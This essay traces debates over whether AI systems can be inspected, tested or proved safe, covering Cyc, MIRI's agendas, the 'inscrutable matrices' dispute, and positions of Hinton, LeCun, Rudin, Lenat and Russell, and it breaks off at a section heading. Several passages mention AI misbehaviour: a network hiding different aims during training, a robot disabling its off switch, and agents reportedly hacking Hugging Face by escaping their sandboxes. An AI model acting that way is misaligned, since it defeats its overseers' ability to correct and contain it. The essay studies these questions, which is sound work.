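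Cyc is a project that Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson defended it during his debate with Yudkowsky, citing Lenat's view that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky responded by proposing to replace every English word in a system with a random string and see what the system could still do. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, would play chess exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but he thought it would know nothing about the real world, and he called its contents "fake knowledge".

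Hanson replied that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random string would also destroy their ability to hold a conversation. This is a fair objection to using the test to measure usefulness, but the test does show that a readable word in a rule is not evidence that the program has the corresponding concept. Yudkowsky used this point against symbolic AI, although Fodor and Pylyshyn had earlier used a similar point about swapping labels against connectionism.

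Yudkowsky's allegiance was to systems whose builders understand them, and the closest established tradition was the probabilistic one. The 1998 message suggests that he held this preference before he made his safety argument, so it may have shaped the argument. He also preferred such systems because he thought AI was unlikely to work without deep insight into intelligence. He kept the safety argument after neural networks became very capable without that insight, which suggests that the argument did not depend on his expectations about performance. However, someone who was simply loyal to well-understood designs would have kept it too.

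### A bet on simple principles

Yudkowsky's plan assumed that intelligence has a theory compact enough for people to understand. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, treat that as an open question. They quote John McCarthy's joke that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", which implies that it would take a few big ideas and then engineering. The opposing view is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose tricks with no simple theory behind it.

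Early writers on advanced AI expected its safety to depend partly on whether intelligence follows from simple principles. If it does, they thought people might be able to design AI transparent enough to be "demonstrably safe". Otherwise, they expected AI systems to be black boxes "too complicated to allow proofs or advance control".

Salamon and her colleagues found evidence that weakly favoured simple principles of intelligence, though they called it "extremely preliminary". With unlimited computing power, a learning program of under 100 lines could eventually predict any source of data as well as any other program could. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution may have been able to make animals more intelligent by enlarging their brains without redesigning them. Complex learning also evolved separately in several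 groups, including crows, elephants, and octopuses and their relatives.

These writers may have been right about simplicity without getting the safety benefit, because a simple theory of learning doesn't guarantee a readable result. The procedure that trains a large language model is short, and its programmers understand it, but it produces billions of weights that people cannot read.

### What the 2013 review added

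In a 2013 review for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser described what he called a common view of transparency in AI. One of his sources was a passage by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that when a learning system uses a complicated neural network, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it reached a judgement. They thought an auditor would have a better chance of understanding a system that used a decision tree or a Bayesian network.

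A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the road is wet and, if it is, whether the car is fast. An auditor can follow the path to any decision. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were comparing systems that all learn from data, so they were not recommending rules written by hand. Muehlhauser added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept would not necessarily be clearer than a large neural network.

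The review also cites Nusser's observation that the methods with the best predictions were usually hard to interpret, while readable ones such as rules and decision trees were usually less accurate. Muehlhauser thought reliability should come first in systems where failure is dangerous. If the common view was right, he wrote, people could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque methods clearer. The latter would include what is now called mechanistic interpretability, so MIRI was recommending more than a return to older kinds of AI.

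Muehlhauser then gave three reasons to doubt the common view, one of which was scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was not sure this would hold with 100,000 of each. A user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to something, which may not be possible with the rules. XCON supports his doubt about scale, because its engineers were already struggling with 6,200 rules.

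He also doubted that the categories were right. Programmers can express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network, so a method's name may not predict how easy a system is to understand. Julia Galliers, whom he quotes, argued in 1988 that a theory written in logic is open to examination, whereas important properties of ordinary computer code are often implicit in the whole system. MYCIN is a counterexample, since the order of its questions depended on how its rules happened to be numbered.

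Finally, he asked how much transparency belongs to a system and how much to the interface through which people view it. He noted that US forces shot down Iran Air Flight 655 partly because a ship's missile system had an unclear interface. Clancey had similarly concluded that whether a representation is a "glass box" depends on the people using it. If that is right, better tools could make a network easier to inspect without changing its weights.

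### Why MIRI reminded people of Cyc

The impression that MIRI belonged to the symbolic tradition persisted. One programmer, who had worked on and off around machine learning since the 1990s and had learned from veterans of 1980s AI companies, thought MIRI's papers had a "Cyc smell" and seemed to treat safety as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution. The programmer was judging mostly from the abstracts, and accepted the correction when another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years. *MIRI's Approach*, the institute's account of its research, says the aim was to find results that would help with future AI systems "regardless of their architecture".

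The programmer's underlying complaint was about people who assume that the inner workings of intelligence can be mostly legible, and it did apply to Yudkowsky in 2008. Cyc's builders wanted people to be able to read the facts, whereas Yudkowsky wanted people to understand the algorithm and the goals and expected the AI to learn most of the facts itself.

The programmer used spam filters to show why the Bayesian version of this hope was tempting. A simple Bayesian filter keeps a separate entry for each word. If "prize" appears in 10% of spam and 0.5% of other mail, seeing it multiplies the odds of spam by 20. Anyone can read that entry and see where it came from. Speech does not divide as neatly into separate pieces of evidence, and a program that recognises it needs large tables of numbers that are much harder to interpret.

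### Do the labels do the work?

By 2022, large neural networks were the leading approach to AI, and Yudkowsky was complaining about "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning a network's tables of weights. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, he said that none of the problems would be impossible to solve with a century and unlimited retries, so he was not claiming that nobody could ever understand the matrices. But he did not expect researchers to get either the century or the retries.

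Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputed the suggestion that some other kind of AI would be easier to read. He started with a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the same mathematics could describe how the season affects someone's exercise and bedroom temperature, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replace the labels, the calculations stay the same but the diagram no longer looks clear.

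Wentworth applies Yudkowsky's test for Cyc to the kind of model Yudkowsky preferred, and borrows his phrase "suggestively-named LISP tokens" (LISP is a programming language popular in symbolic AI). He argues that interpreting a system means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, so a node labelled "tree" needs as much checking as a neuron that seems to respond to trees.

He is right that a label proves nothing about the world, but some checks can be done without labels. If someone had replaced the names of ONCOCIN's conditions with random strings, the checker would have found the same faults, although a doctor would have needed the names to decide whether the faults mattered. Readable structure therefore helps people check whether a system is consistent, even when it doesn't help them check whether it is correct.

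A reader made the related point that researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known inference method on an enormous Bayesian network, even if they could not interpret most of the nodes. Someone who builds a Bayesian network starts with that knowledge. Wentworth partly accepted this. He also conceded that, for systems of the same size, parts drift from their supposed meanings much more when a computer generates the system than when people write it.

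Another reader thought the title was too strong and asked how many unlabelled numbers each method would need for the same task. A method that needs 5 is plainly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but nobody can read a method that needs a trillion or a quadrillion. Wentworth's claim therefore fails for small models that people write themselves, but is much more convincing for systems that learn about the whole world from data.

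### Is the difficulty in the matrices or in the world?

The forum user 1a3orn went further in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that an easier alternative probably does not exist.

1a3orn's first argument is that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units. Evolution repeatedly made animals cleverer by giving them more neurons, and networks trained in a few years overtook specialised programs that took engineers decades to build. Salamon and her colleagues had used similar facts about brains as evidence that intelligence might be intelligible. Both conclusions can be true, since a simple recipe can produce something complicated. 1a3orn acknowledges that this evidence isn't proof, and it can't rule out a design that nobody has tried.

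1a3orn then compares matrices with other connectionist systems known to be possible. Biological neurons fire at different times, which makes their interactions harder to follow. In an artificial brain built from physical components, even reading the strength of one connection could be a major task. Anyone with a copy of a digital network can read every number in it exactly. This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that matrices are easier to study than brains.

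A model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent much of what people write about, which is nearly everything. 1a3orn predicts that any such model would be hard to interpret at first, however it was built, because the difficulty comes from the subject it has learned.

The prediction is plausible as a minimum, since nobody could fit that much knowledge into a system that a person can read in an afternoon. But some ways of storing the knowledge may be harder to read than others. One reader of this debate gave the example of a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, by combining waves. A programmer could write the same calculation in one short line. Another participant objected that this task was unusually tidy, and that a program for recognising images might contain a million variables with meaningless names. The example still shows that a training method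 can make a system harder to read than its subject requires.

1a3orn also objects that "inscrutable" describes our lack of understanding rather than a property of the matrices. An astronomer in 1600 might have found Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions incomprehensible, but Kepler used them to discover his laws. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008, when he told an admirer of neural networks that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about a person's state of mind. So the two sides shared several premises, and they disagreed on the factual question of whether anyone would understand the networks in time.

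### Restricting how a system is built

On 6 August 2025, a researcher asked on the forum LessWrong whether inscrutable AI had always been inevitable. As the researcher framed it, programmers must either write facts such as "tires are usually black" into an AI by hand, which repeats Cyc, or write a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but GPT-3 is inscrutable even though the algorithm that trained it was simple and legible too.

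Some people replied that a better algorithm might have stored its concepts in a known format, even if there were a billion of them. Others suggested separating an AI's knowledge from its values, so that its model of the world could be unreadable as long as people could read its values and be sure those were right. This is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted in 2008, and it avoids the dilemma because facts about tires can stay unreadable. But nobody in the discussion had a method for building a capable system with that separation.

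The strongest reply came from computer security. Its author argued that people make a complex artefact secure by restricting how they build it, rather than trying to secure it afterwards. Programmers who use a suitable language and well-understood patterns can often prove things about their software quite easily. The author doubted that anyone could do the same for 175 billion numbers that training had produced by unknown means.

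The example was the Collatz conjecture. It concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number and repeats one step, which halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence climbs to 52 and reaches 1 after sixteen steps. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and as of August 2025 nobody had proved it. If a safety-critical program contains a problem like this, its owners may be unable to prove even that it will finish. They can avoid the problem by allowing only loops that make a number smaller every time. A loop that starts at 1,000 and subtracts at least one at each step must reach zero within 1,000 steps.

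This argument is stronger than the complaint about matrices, partly because it does not depend on symbols. The Collatz procedure is about as readable as a program can be, yet mathematicians still could not prove what it does. So people may be able to read a system without being able to prove things about it. Engineers can also restrict a neural network so that some property is easy to prove, even if they cannot interpret its weights.

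However, the argument shows only that proofs are easier for systems built with proof in mind, not that anyone can build a highly capable AI under such restrictions. If Sutton is right that building in human understanding limits what a system can do, the restricted system may perform worse than an unrestricted one.

### Safety without readable weights

In 2023, Quintin Pope rejected the comparison between AI safety and computer security. Pope, who studied how values form in people and in AI systems, was responding to an interview in which Yudkowsky had called an AI catastrophe nearly certain. Pope put the chance at about 5%. He argued that most fields are unlike security, where an opponent is always searching for a flaw. Users may attack a network after its release, but he did not think a network was its developers' opponent during training. He considered raising children a better comparison.

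Parents influence their children's values without being able to read the children's neurons. Pope thought that human values come from fairly simple learning processes acting on experience, and that neural network training works similarly. Developers choose a network's training data and decide which behaviour to reward, which gives them more control than parents have. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and the model is then trained to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Pope expected such methods to keep working as networks improved, because previous advances had usually been compatible with them.

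If he is right, safety does not depend on a design that humans can read. But his argument gives reasons to expect good behaviour without guaranteeing it, so developers would still have to rely on testing the system's behaviour to find out whether the training had worked. One reader also asked what would happen if someone chose to reward bad behaviour, which no theory of learning can prevent.

Pope's conclusion matches his own preference as closely as Yudkowsky's matches his, since Pope was optimistic about neural networks and had a theory of how they learn. Still, researchers can investigate the main question on which they disagree. If a network behaved well in tests while hiding different aims, it would be working against its developers even during training, and Pope's comparison with children would be much less reassuring.

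## What leading figures said about explanation, testing and trust

By the late 2010s, courts and hospitals were using predictive models that the people affected could not understand, and lawyers were arguing over whether European law gave those people a right to an explanation. Prominent researchers began to say publicly whether anyone should trust a system that nobody can explain. We can date most of these statements and compare them with each researcher's earlier work.

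### Judging by results

In a 2018 interview with WIRED, Geoffrey Hinton said it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He wanted them to regulate the systems based on how well they perform. Hinton worked at Google at the time and shared that year's Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks.

One reason to agree with Hinton is that people can't explain much of what they do either. In a separate interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he describes a writer halfway through a sentence. A word comes to mind because it fits, but the writer has no idea how that happened, and any explanation they give afterwards is a story with some truth in it. The physicians in Clancey's research similarly struggled to justify rules they followed every day.

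In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton replied to the kind of argument that says people can't explain their actions. He wrote the essay for a symposium in California, and pointed out that every speaker there could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to get them to the event. He also doubted that anyone who makes this argument has stopped asking other people to explain their actions.

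When they discuss explanation, Hinton means the process in the brain that produces a decision, and Lipton means reasons that refer to how the world works. If a doctor withholds tetracycline because it stains growing teeth, another doctor can check that reason and decide whether it applies without knowing what happened in the first doctor's brain. So the comparison with people shows that we can trust someone without understanding their brain, but not that we can do without reasons.

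### The debate of December 2017

Lipton wrote his essay for a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers leaned towards interpretability, writing in their abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that "straightforward black-box models will not suffice" for safe self-driving cars. They also staged a debate in which Rich Caruana, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, argued that interpretability is necessary and LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, argued that it is not.

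Caruana's main example came from his own work, which he describes in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. He and his colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. A less accurate model, made of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying.

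The pattern was real. Lipton (2016) explains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that patients with asthma died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have treated them less aggressively and removed the reason they survived. The network had learned from the same data, and nobody could tell what else it had picked up, so Caruana's team decided it was too dangerous to use on patients.

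As with Platzer's rain detector, testing the network on other cases from the same records would not have exposed the error, because the asthma patients in those cases had also received extra care.

According to people who watched the debate, LeCun replied that testing is what matters in the end, and that people used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. On the pneumonia case he conceded only that testers have to be careful. He had clinical trials in mind, which are a much better test than old records. A trial in which the model decided who received care could have exposed the asthma error, but perhaps only after some patients had died. Someone who could read the rules found the error without putting patients at risk. But this worked only because the reader already knew that asthma is dangerous, and a false rule about some obscure blood marker might have gone unnoticed.

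The surviving record of the debate is uneven. The conference listing, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names three of the debaters, misspelling LeCun's name, but doesn't give their sides or arguments. Some of the criticism relied on a live Twitter summary that made LeCun sound careless about deaths in clinical trials. A viewer of the recording objected that he had described trials that begin with animals and stop if too many patients die. Short quotations from the debate may therefore be unreliable, but datapythonista's *My NIPS write up* links to a video, so readers can still recover the arguments.

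LeCun clearly held this position, since he repeated it six years later. Cassan reports in *AI in Healthcare* that LeCun said "Testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is" at a December 2023 discussion hosted by Nabla, a medical AI company. LeCun also called human explanations "mostly rationalizations", and gave the example of a taxi passenger, who trusts the driver's brain without an explanation of it.

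### What a demand for proof had cost

LeCun's reasons for this view are clearer from another argument he had at the same conference, with Google researcher Ali Rahimi. While accepting an award for earlier work, Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become "alchemy". Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes him as wanting systems that affect healthcare and elections to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

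The next day, LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years.

The proofs LeCun had in mind concern training, which is like walking downhill in fog, where height stands for the model's error. With convex methods, the landscape is a single bowl, so mathematicians can prove that a careful walker will reach the bottom. A neural network's landscape can have many valleys, so there was no guarantee of reaching the lowest point, although the networks worked in practice. By his account, researchers chose methods they could prove things about over methods that performed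 better.

This is the most direct evidence from any of these figures that an allegiance may have shaped a view of verifiability. LeCun had seen a preference for proof nearly end the approach he had spent his career on, and he said so when he objected to a new call for rigour. But a proof about training does not show that the trained model is safe. A convex model trained on the pneumonia records would reliably reach the lowest possible training loss, but it might still make the asthma error.

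Rahimi, like LeCun, worked in machine learning, so their dispute was not between the symbolic and connectionist camps. Rahimi soon explained that he was asking for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea of simple general theorems but doubted that there would be any specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

### Which models can people read?

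Caruana and his allies assumed that some kinds of model are readable and others are not. Lipton had challenged that assumption in his 2016 paper. He complained that researchers used the word "interpretable" without defining it, and he separated three things it might mean:

- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Each part of the model has a meaning that a person can grasp.
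- Mathematicians understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

Lipton then compared neural networks with linear models, or weighted sums. Linear models are clearly more transparent in the last of these senses, but not always in the others. Nobody can work through a linear model with a million inputs, and Lipton thought that a long enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact network. To perform as well as a network, linear models also often need inputs that experts have heavily processed, which may mean little to a reader.

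Even a small linear model can mislead. Suppose old people are more likely to catch flu and more likely to be vaccinated. A model that predicts flu without using age may give vaccination a positive weight, and adding age may turn that weight negative. Both models are easy to read, but a reader who takes the weight as the vaccine's effect would wrongly conclude from the first that vaccination causes flu.

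Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues strongly for readable models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in a journal in 2019) criticizes the practice of training one model to explain another. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches only 90% of the time misdescribes the model in the remaining cases, and an approximate list of rules extracted from a network has the same weakness.

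An explanation can also match every prediction and still give a false reason. Suppose a model predicts new arrests from a defendant's age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model built to explain the first could imitate it fairly well with a rule about race. A black defendant would then hear that the prediction was based on race, although the original model never used it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still help doctors understand a system and use it to make more accurate decisions.

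Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS did no better than a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three.

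An algorithm found that rule list by minimizing the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, adding a fourth rule is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. The search is computationally hard, but it took under a minute on the Florida data. Although the list was learned from data rather than written by hand, it is legible by design and looks like a tiny expert system.

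Experts designed COMPAS, which is not a neural network. Rudin judged from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it. The owner keeps it secret because a company can't charge much for a model with only three rules. Rudin therefore considered banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate model that people can understand exists.

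Rudin and Caruana disagreed about how often intelligible models are less accurate. Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, says that the most accurate models are usually the least intelligible, so requiring intelligibility limits the accuracy of the models that can safely be used. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for tables of meaningful data. She became interested in readable models while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Because her team could read the results, they found mistakes in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

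Rudin's experience led her towards inspection, much as LeCun's led him away from proof, but they were working on different problems. Court records come with columns such as "age" and "prior offences", whereas an image is a grid of pixels, and Rudin grants that deep networks have a large advantage on images. Her evidence doesn't apply to language models, for which nobody has an equivalent three-rule model.

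### What Cyc could offer a language model

Douglas Lenat, Cyc's founder, directly addressed language models in a paper with Gary Marcus, a psychologist who was a well-known critic of deep learning long before ChatGPT. Marcus publicly debated LeCun at New York University in October 2017. The announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, describes LeCun as relying on general learning mechanisms and Marcus as calling for much more built-in structure.

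In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list sixteen things a trustworthy general AI should be able to do, starting with explaining its answers. Anyone should be able to keep asking it why until the answers reach first principles or given facts, and each fact should come with its source. They thought language models couldn't do this or most of the other things on the list. Some of their evidence is now out of date, such as ChatGPT's inability to say whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Their point about sources holds up better, because a model can answer correctly without anyone being able to trace where the answer came from.

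Cyc can explain a conclusion by showing the reasoning steps that led to it. In one example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc has rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". It assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the rules step by step until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the person is smiling.

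The logic is sound, but the rules are true only most of the time, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. They acknowledge that long chains of such rules can go wrong. If each of six rules holds 95% of the time, and exceptions are independent, all six hold about 74% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. Even if each step were 99% reliable, all of them would hold only about 37% of the time. A reader can follow every step of such an argument even though at least one step probably fails. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, and Cyc also weighs arguments against one another, preferring specific ones to general ones.

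Cyc contained a general theorem prover that could in principle work on anything in its knowledge base. Lenat admits in a footnote that it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row had timed out. His team had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. It could be inspected, but its builders had given up on general proof as a practical tool.

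They proposed combining the two kinds of AI. Cyc would catch a language model's false statements and supply reasons, while the language model would help translate English into Cyc's logical language. In an early attempt, the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation wrongly represented the date, instead of the person, as doing the touching.

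Lenat's conviction is hard to separate from his commercial interest, since his company, Cycorp, owned Cyc. Outsiders also had limited means of checking the claims made for it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up the same list of requirements, but describes Cyc as closed and proprietary and suggests this may be why few researchers adopted Cyc's approach. Cyc can show a user the reasons for an answer, but people outside the company can't audit its tens of millions of handwritten statements because they aren't allowed to see them.

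### LeCun's case against language models

Although LeCun said that tests are enough, he is not content with just testing language models. In slides from three months after the Nabla discussion, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are "controllable & safe" and added "By design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he says that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them.

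LeCun gives his reason in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, so training always leaves a long tail uncovered. LeCun was explaining why models that seem brilliant suddenly produce nonsense, but the argument applies equally to safety. It also reconciles his two positions. A trial of a pneumonia model can sample the kind of patients it will be used on, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ever type into a chatbot.

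His alternative is "objective-driven" AI. Such a system has a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. The system uses this model to search for a sequence of actions that achieves an objective. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos, guardrails would restrict this search while the system is running.

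A kitchen robot might have two ways to carry a hot pan to the table. One takes 20 seconds and passes 30 centimetres from a child, and the other takes 35 seconds and stays two metres away. If a guardrail forbids any plan that comes within a metre of a person, the robot has to take the slower route, even if it was never trained around children and however a request is worded. This kind of checking by construction has a real advantage over hoping that training covered the case.

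However, the guardrail applies only to what the robot predicts. If the world model predicts that the child will stand still but the child runs, the plan satisfies the guardrail and the pan still hits the child. LeCun's world model is itself a trained network, so somebody has to check it by one of the usual methods. He also wants it to discard details that it can't predict, and a guardrail can't protect anything the model has discarded. Under his design, developers would have to ensure accurate predictions instead of safe responses to an endless variety of prompts. That may well be easier, but he has not shown that the design makes the system safe.

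LeCun also has a stake in the answer, because he left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop this kind of AI. In October 2026 he sounded less critical of language models. The Korean journalist Park Ji-eun (박, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reports that he told an audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that an AI takeover is science fiction. This doesn't strictly contradict his criticism, since fine-tuning can prevent many dangerous answers without guaranteeing that it prevents them all. But he tends to stress the gaps in language models' safeguards when he compares them with his own design, and the safeguards themselves when he answers people who want to slow AI down.

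### Russell's case for proof

Russell argues for "provably beneficial" AI, which demands more than testing or readable reasons. He also argues for "well-founded" systems, made of components whose meaning is clear enough for engineers to reason about the whole system. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes that machines pursue what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is.

An example shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that an action is worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. If the robot acts without asking, the expected result is 7 − 3, or 4 points. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner switches it off whenever the action would do harm, the expected result is 7 points. The robot does better by its own standard if it does not disable its off switch. A robot that was certain of the benefit would gain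 nothing by letting the owner decide.

This proof concerns an idealised robot and assumes that its owner knows what is good for them. A confused owner might stop the helpful action and allow the harmful one. The proof also doesn't cover existing language models, since nobody has shown that training gives them this kind of uncertainty. Russell's approach requires building a different kind of system. LeCun agrees that a different kind is needed, but he has never made proof a condition.

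### Does allegiance predict the answer?

The table sets out these positions. "Not addressed" means that the statements discussed here don't deal with the question.

| Researcher | Prior allegiance | Can anyone check a language model? | Preferred method of checking | Remedy | View of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Neural networks | Not addressed; in 2018 he favoured performance tests for AI systems generally | Behavioural testing | Regulate by performance | Deeply concerned since 2023 |
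| LeCun | Neural networks | Only in part, because training can't cover every prompt | Testing for medical AI, construction for general AI | World models with guardrails | Not worried about extinction |
| Caruana | Machine learning, including neural networks | Not addressed | Inspection | Intelligible models for critical uses | Not addressed |
| Rudin | Machine learning with readable models | Not addressed | Inspection, through legible design | Prefer readable models wherever they are as accurate | Not addressed |
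| Lenat | Symbolic AI | Not without help from a system like Cyc | Inspection of reasoning and sources | Combine language models with Cyc | Not addressed |
| Marcus | Built-in structure, critic of deep learning | As Lenat | As Lenat | As Lenat | More worried about unreliable AI than extinction |
| Russell | Probabilistic AI | Not by proof | Proof | Well-founded systems that are uncertain about human wishes | Seriously concerned |

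Allegiance poorly predicts views of catastrophic risk. Hinton and LeCun shared a prize for the same line of work. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) describes how Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn of existential danger. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Bengio and Russell side with Hinton, though Russell comes from a different tradition.

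LeCun's reaction to recent accidents fits his low estimate of the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. He evidently believes both that language models come with no guarantee and that the consequences will be manageable.

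Allegiance predicts the preferred method somewhat better. Hinton and LeCun both started from testing, and both thought that people demand too much explanation. Lenat and Marcus wanted to see the reasoning. But this is a very small sample of three cases, since Lenat and Marcus wrote their paper together. If the choice between testing and inspection were random in each case, the same pattern would appear one time in eight.

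Caruana and Rudin weaken the pattern further, because both preferred inspection though neither came from symbolic AI. Caruana had helped to train the network he refused to use. They worked on medical and legal decisions, where a readable model was available and someone could lose their life or freedom because of a mistake. These tasks seem to explain their choice better than any allegiance to symbolic or connectionist AI does.

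Employment, rather than allegiance, could also explain these views. Hinton was at Google when he opposed mandatory explanations, LeCun was at Facebook and then Meta when he defended testing, and Lenat ran the company that sold traceable reasoning. Each favoured a standard that his employer's products could meet. That doesn't make any of them insincere, since people often join companies whose approach they already believe in. But in the cases that look like the strongest evidence for the influence of allegiance, each man also had a financial reason to hold the same view.

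These seven people are famous partly because they say striking things. Hinton's "complete disaster" spread more widely than a milder remark would have, and a connectionist who wanted both good tests and decent explanations would be less likely to appear in a list like this one. The seven were also often answering different questions. Hinton was talking about what regulators should demand, Rudin about what courts should use, and Lenat and Marcus about what a general AI should be able to do. If someone had asked Hinton whether a judge should rely on a secret score with 130 inputs when three rules work equally well, he might have given Rudin's answer.

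## Which research programmes were started and dropped, 2014–2025

A research programme is better evidence of what researchers believe makes AI safe than what they tell an interviewer, because it takes years of work and funding. But their choice of programme also depends on which kind of AI they expect companies to build. Suppose a team thinks it has a 50% chance of making a readable design safe, and that there is a 2% chance of anyone using that design for advanced AI. It thinks it has a 5% chance of making neural networks safe, and that there is a 90% chance of companies using them. By the team's estimates, work on neural networks has a 4.5% chance of producing a safe system that is used, against 1% for the readable design, although the team thinks it is ten times as likely to make the readable design safe.

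### Theory before engineering

MIRI's first technical agenda, from 2014, became known as agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein argued in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that testing could not justify enough confidence in a system smarter than people, "even if the testing is extensive". They described an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

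They wanted researchers to understand precisely what problem an AI system should solve before anyone built one. They compared this to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but programmers who understand it can say what their shortcuts are meant to approximate.

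One problem in the agenda grew out of Yudkowsky's hope of preserving an AI's goals through a billion rewrites. Suppose an AI that relies on formal proof wants to approve a smarter successor that uses the same logic. The AI could reason that the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe, that everything this logic proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe. But Gödel showed that a consistent logic powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and "everything this logic proves is true" implies that the logic is consistent. A logic that could prove this about itself would be inconsistent, and could therefore prove any action safe, even a harmful one. As a result, even an agent made entirely of readable logic would have trouble verifying a copy of itself.

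The agenda required very few assumptions about neural networks in particular. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that nobody could write a rule for recognising cats in images, and for the same reason they expected an AI to learn human values from examples. They left out program verification because many others were working on it. But they assumed that checking any very capable system would require a theory that did not yet exist. They knew that engineers had often built things before there was a theory of them, as LeCun later said of steam engines, but thought that theory had to come first when mistakes could kill people.

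### Two agendas for machine learning

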